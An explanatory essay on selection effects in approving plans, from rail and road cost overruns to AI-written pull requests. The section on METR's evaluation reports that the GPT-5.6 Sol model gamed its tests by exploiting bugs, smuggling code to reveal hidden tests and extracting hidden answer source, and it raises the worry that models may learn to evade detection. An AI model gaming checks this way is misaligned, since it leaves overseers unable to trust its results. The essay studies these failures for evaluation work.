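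Open-ended plans, such as a factory design or a research programme, are harder to review because nobody knows the correct answer, at least until years later. Wen and colleagues could train their control models on true correctness because every task had a known answer. Developers training models on open-ended plans have to rely on reviewers' judgements instead. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on such judgements removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI-generated research that had passed human review could then contain more errors than comparable human research. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the lack of known answers makes it difficult to test.

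## Records of approved projects and deployed AI agents

In most of the experiments, researchers could check rejected plans as well as approved ones. Outside the laboratory, organisations usually find out how good a plan was only by carrying it out, so they learn little about the plans they rejected. Large transport projects have some of the best records. Promoters, such as a city that wants a railway, forecast the cost and traffic. A government compares these forecasts and funds some of the projects. Years later, anyone can check the funded projects' results against their forecasts.

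### Overruns and missing passengers

Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the unfittest*, documents how much such forecasts tend to differ from the results. Costs in this table are in constant prices and measured against the budget at the time of the decision to build.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Actual traffic compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% (58 projects) | 51.4% lower (25 projects) |
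| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% (33 projects) | no figure |
| Roads | 20.4% (167 projects) | 9.5% higher (183 projects) |

Nine in ten projects cost more than forecast, and overruns did not shrink over the 70 years of data. Rail passenger forecasts were, on average, about twice actual ridership.

Some of these projects were probably false passes. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more to build than planned and earned half the expected revenue, and a later evaluation concluded that the British economy would have been better off without it. But a project that goes over budget may still have been a good plan, since a railway may be worth its higher price.

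Flyvbjerg considers three explanations. The first is honest error, which he rejects because such errors should centre on zero and shrink as forecasters gain experience. The second is optimism, but he doubts that a whole profession could stay deluded for decades. He therefore favours the third, *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding. In interviews for a British study, planners and officials described pressure to do this. One planner said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that high costs make national funding less likely.

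Flyvbjerg calls the result "survival of the un-fittest". The projects that look best on paper win the money, and they tend to have the most exaggerated forecasts. This is also a selection effect, so his critics dispute where the errors come from, not whether choosing by forecast favours large ones.

### Overruns from honest forecasts

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that Flyvbjerg's argument against honest error fails. In their model, each project has a true payoff *X* and a forecast payoff *Y*, which contains random noise. Forecasts are unbiased, so *Y* − *X* averages zero over all candidates. A project is more likely to go ahead the further its forecast exceeds a threshold *c*. Chance and politics can also affect the decision, as long as a higher forecast makes approval more likely.

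The chosen projects therefore do worse than forecast on average, even though nobody lied. This is the optimizer's curse, described by Smith and Winkler, applied to public spending. Nobody builds the rejected projects, so nobody sees the overly pessimistic forecasts that would have balanced the overly optimistic ones.

Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the size of this effect using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated, and the estimates overstated their benefits by about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures were around 30%. In another simulation, with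 errors of 40% and one project in ten chosen, the cost overrun was almost 40%.

Selection alone could therefore produce overruns close to those in Flyvbjerg's table. Rail traffic is harder to explain this way, because the average rail forecast overstated traffic by 105.6%, while benefits were overstated by almost 30% in the simulation where one project in ten was chosen. Selection could account for the difference only if rail forecasts were much noisier than the simulated ones or competition for funding was much stronger. Both sides have trouble explaining road forecasts, because road promoters also compete for funding but their traffic forecasts were slightly too low on average.

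The paper also proves that the chosen projects are better on average than projects picked at random, provided that better projects tend to get better forecasts. "Survival of the un-fittest" should therefore not be taken too literally. If exaggeration is unrelated to quality, it acts like extra noise, and choosing by forecast still gives better results than choosing at random. The chosen projects are worse than average only if promoters of poor projects exaggerate so much more than others that the ranking reverses. This is possible because poor projects need more exaggeration to win.

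Some of the paper's general claims need stronger assumptions than it states. Errors that average zero over the pool don't guarantee that the chosen projects will disappoint on average, because forecasts shrunk towards a correct prior have such errors without causing disappointment on average. The paper also claims that a higher threshold always increases the average disappointment. This is true when payoffs and errors are normally distributed, but not when a few projects are truly exceptional and forecast errors are modest. In that case, the projects that clear an extremely high threshold are mostly the exceptional ones, so the disappointment shrinks again. The claim that a higher threshold always improves the chosen projects also fails for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

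### Telling selection from deception

Suppose projects' true values and honest forecast errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the government builds the projects with the highest forecasts. This table compares honest forecasts with forecasts that promoters have all inflated by 10 points. Each figure is the average forecast minus the average true value.

| Share of projects built | Honest: built | Honest: rejected | Inflated: built | Inflated: rejected |
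|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | – | 10 | – |
| 50% | 5.6 | −5.6 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 9.9 | −2.5 | 19.9 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 12.4 | −1.4 | 22.4 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 18.8 | −0.2 | 28.8 | 9.8 |

Someone who saw only the built projects could easily confuse honest forecasts with inflated ones. Honest forecasts when the government builds a fifth of projects give almost the same overestimate as inflated forecasts when it builds them all. In both cases, the overestimate grows as the government becomes choosier, so that pattern is a sign of selection but doesn't rule out deception. The rejected projects distinguish the two cases, because honest forecasts slightly underestimate them while inflated forecasts overestimate them.

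Eliasson and Fosgerau had no outcomes for rejected projects, and larger collections of finished projects lack them too. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2021) describes a later dataset by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester with 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. The dataset records cost and benefit overruns, which only projects that went ahead can have.

A third result from the 2013 paper provides a partial test that uses data only from built projects. If errors simply add to the true value, the overestimate should be smaller for projects that turn out better, because an excellent project can be chosen without a forecast that is too high. In the example with a fifth of projects built, honest forecasts overestimate a built project of average true value by 16.8 points, one that is two standard deviations better by 3.6, and one that is three standard deviations better by 0.8. If promoters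 inflate every forecast by 10 points, the figures are 26.8, 13.6 and 10.8, so the overestimate levels off near 10 instead of zero. But if promoters exaggerate only when a project would otherwise be rejected, the overestimate again vanishes for the best projects, and this test can't detect the deception.

### Swedish estimates from plan to completion

In more recent Swedish data, costs rose mostly before the final go-ahead. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed projects from their first appearance in the national plan, adjusting for rising construction prices. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between that first estimate and the point when a project was ready to start. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were only 4% above the estimate at the final go-ahead.

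The government can formally cancel a project at several stages but rarely does, so selection depends mostly on the early estimates. If selection causes the overruns, the errors should be concentrated in those estimates, and the late ones should be nearly unbiased because they hardly affect which projects go ahead. The data fit this well, but they also fit deception, since a promoter has little reason to exaggerate once a project is unlikely to be cancelled. Some of the increase comes from people adding features during planning rather than from forecast error.

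Eliasson doubts that deception by the estimators is a large part of the Swedish problem. The national Transport Administration, with which he is affiliated, plans the projects, and its budget doesn't depend on any one project looking cheap. He accepts that outside promoters have reasons to exaggerate, and notes that the government sometimes orders a project added to the plan before anyone has assessed it properly.

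The most common change in estimated cost was close to zero, and half of all projects had increases of 20% or less, but a minority had enormous increases. This suggests another honest source of error, since early estimates seem to reflect the most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects go very badly. Such estimates are too low across the whole pool, even without selection or lies. If someone found that forecasts for rejected projects were also too optimistic, that would rule out selection as the only cause but would not prove deception.

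Sweden could run the missing test without building any rejected projects. Cost estimates made late in planning there are close to final costs, so the Transport Administration could take a random sample of rejected candidates, plan them in the same detail as projects that are ready to start, and compare the new estimates with the old ones. This would be expensive, and the planners would have to avoid adding features.

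Adding a fixed percentage to every cost estimate, a standard remedy for overruns, makes budgets more realistic but does little to change which projects are chosen. Flyvbjerg reports British figures under which a rail budget needs an extra 40% to have a 50% chance of being enough, and an extra 68% to have a 90% chance. As Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, adding the same percentage to every project leaves their order unchanged, so a government that funds a fixed number of projects will fund the same ones.

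### Three scores for one AI agent

With AI agents, a closer check can come within days instead of decades. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR summarises an agent's ability as a *50% time horizon*. It gives the agent software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

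GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task prohibited. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The result depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

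| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The highest is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks, and the lowest depends on which attempts METR recognised as cheating. The wording of the instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

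The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, but this ratio doesn't measure how many false passes there were for each honest one. A time horizon is the point where a curve crosses 50%, and if the curve is nearly flat there, rescoring a few long tasks can move that point a long way. METR also reported that when it left out the cheating attempts, several of the long tasks had no attempts left, so it must have detected cheating in every attempt at those tasks. Any success recorded on them would have been a false pass. This resembles the experiments with programs and mathematics problems, where false passes made up a larger share of approvals on hard tasks.

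The cheating also let the agent learn about its reviewer during the task, since it revealed hidden tests that could help the agent aim for a false pass. Removing the feedback from intermediate submissions would at least stop agents from learning about the tests this way.

A closer check can miss cheating too, so even the 11.3-hour figure may include some false passes. The figure may also understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if cheating had been impossible. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, but says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

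### Twice as many pull requests

Software companies already approve large numbers of changes written by AI, and one company's records seem to show this going well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

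By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

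The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if thinner review had let many more bad changes through. The merge rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call that essentially flat, although the share that didn't merge rose by two thirds. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other downsides.

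This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it has little to do with choosing among approved plans. A developer normally submits one change for a task and merges it if it passes. No theory in the earlier sections predicts that a larger number of such changes will make each approved one riskier. Weaker review should make it riskier, but developers using AI may also have submitted better changes. Even if the same share of approved changes were bad, a 3.1-fold increase in volume would mean about three times as many bad changes each month.

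Developers may also have chosen among several versions of a change before submitting one. An AI tool can write the versions, and a developer can submit the first that passes the company's automated tests. The company's review records would contain only that version.

### What reverts can detect

A merge is weak evidence of careful review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. A revert is better evidence about quality because it means somebody regretted the change. But a flawed change is reverted only if somebody notices the flaw, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it.

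Suppose 50 of every 1,000 merged changes are bad and developers revert 20 of them. Later, 80 of every 1,000 are bad and developers still revert 20. The revert rate is 2% both times, although the share of approved changes that are bad has risen from 5% to 8%. Developers now revert 25% of bad changes instead of 40%, which is plausible if the new flaws are subtler or if fewer people have read the code closely enough to recognise them.

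AI also makes repairs less work to write, so developers may patch more bad changes instead of reverting them. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reverts. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired new mistakes, but the researchers couldn't tell these from fixes to older bugs. AI tools also give changes more consistent titles, which may have made fixes easier to count.

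The researchers tried to check this by looking at what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix after merging an AI-written change than after another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The developers seem to have been busier in general, which counts against a wave of quick repairs. However, this check would miss a fix made by a colleague or one made months later.

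The study also found that AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely than other pull requests to be reverts. This doesn't show that AI-written changes are undone less often, because it measures how often developers use AI to undo earlier changes.

Delays also make the revert rate look better when pull request volume is growing. The company's volume grew by an average of roughly 9% a month. If a flaw takes three months to surface, developers revert it when monthly volume is about 30% higher than when they merged it, so reverts make up a smaller share of the total.

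Reverts can therefore reveal a sudden increase in obvious failures, but not a gradual increase in flaws that the company's reviewers, tests and users all miss. To look for those flaws, the company could have engineers examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no human reviewed, without knowing how each was approved. It could also run the sampled code against much larger test suites, as researchers do in program repair experiments, and trace service failures back to the changes that caused them.
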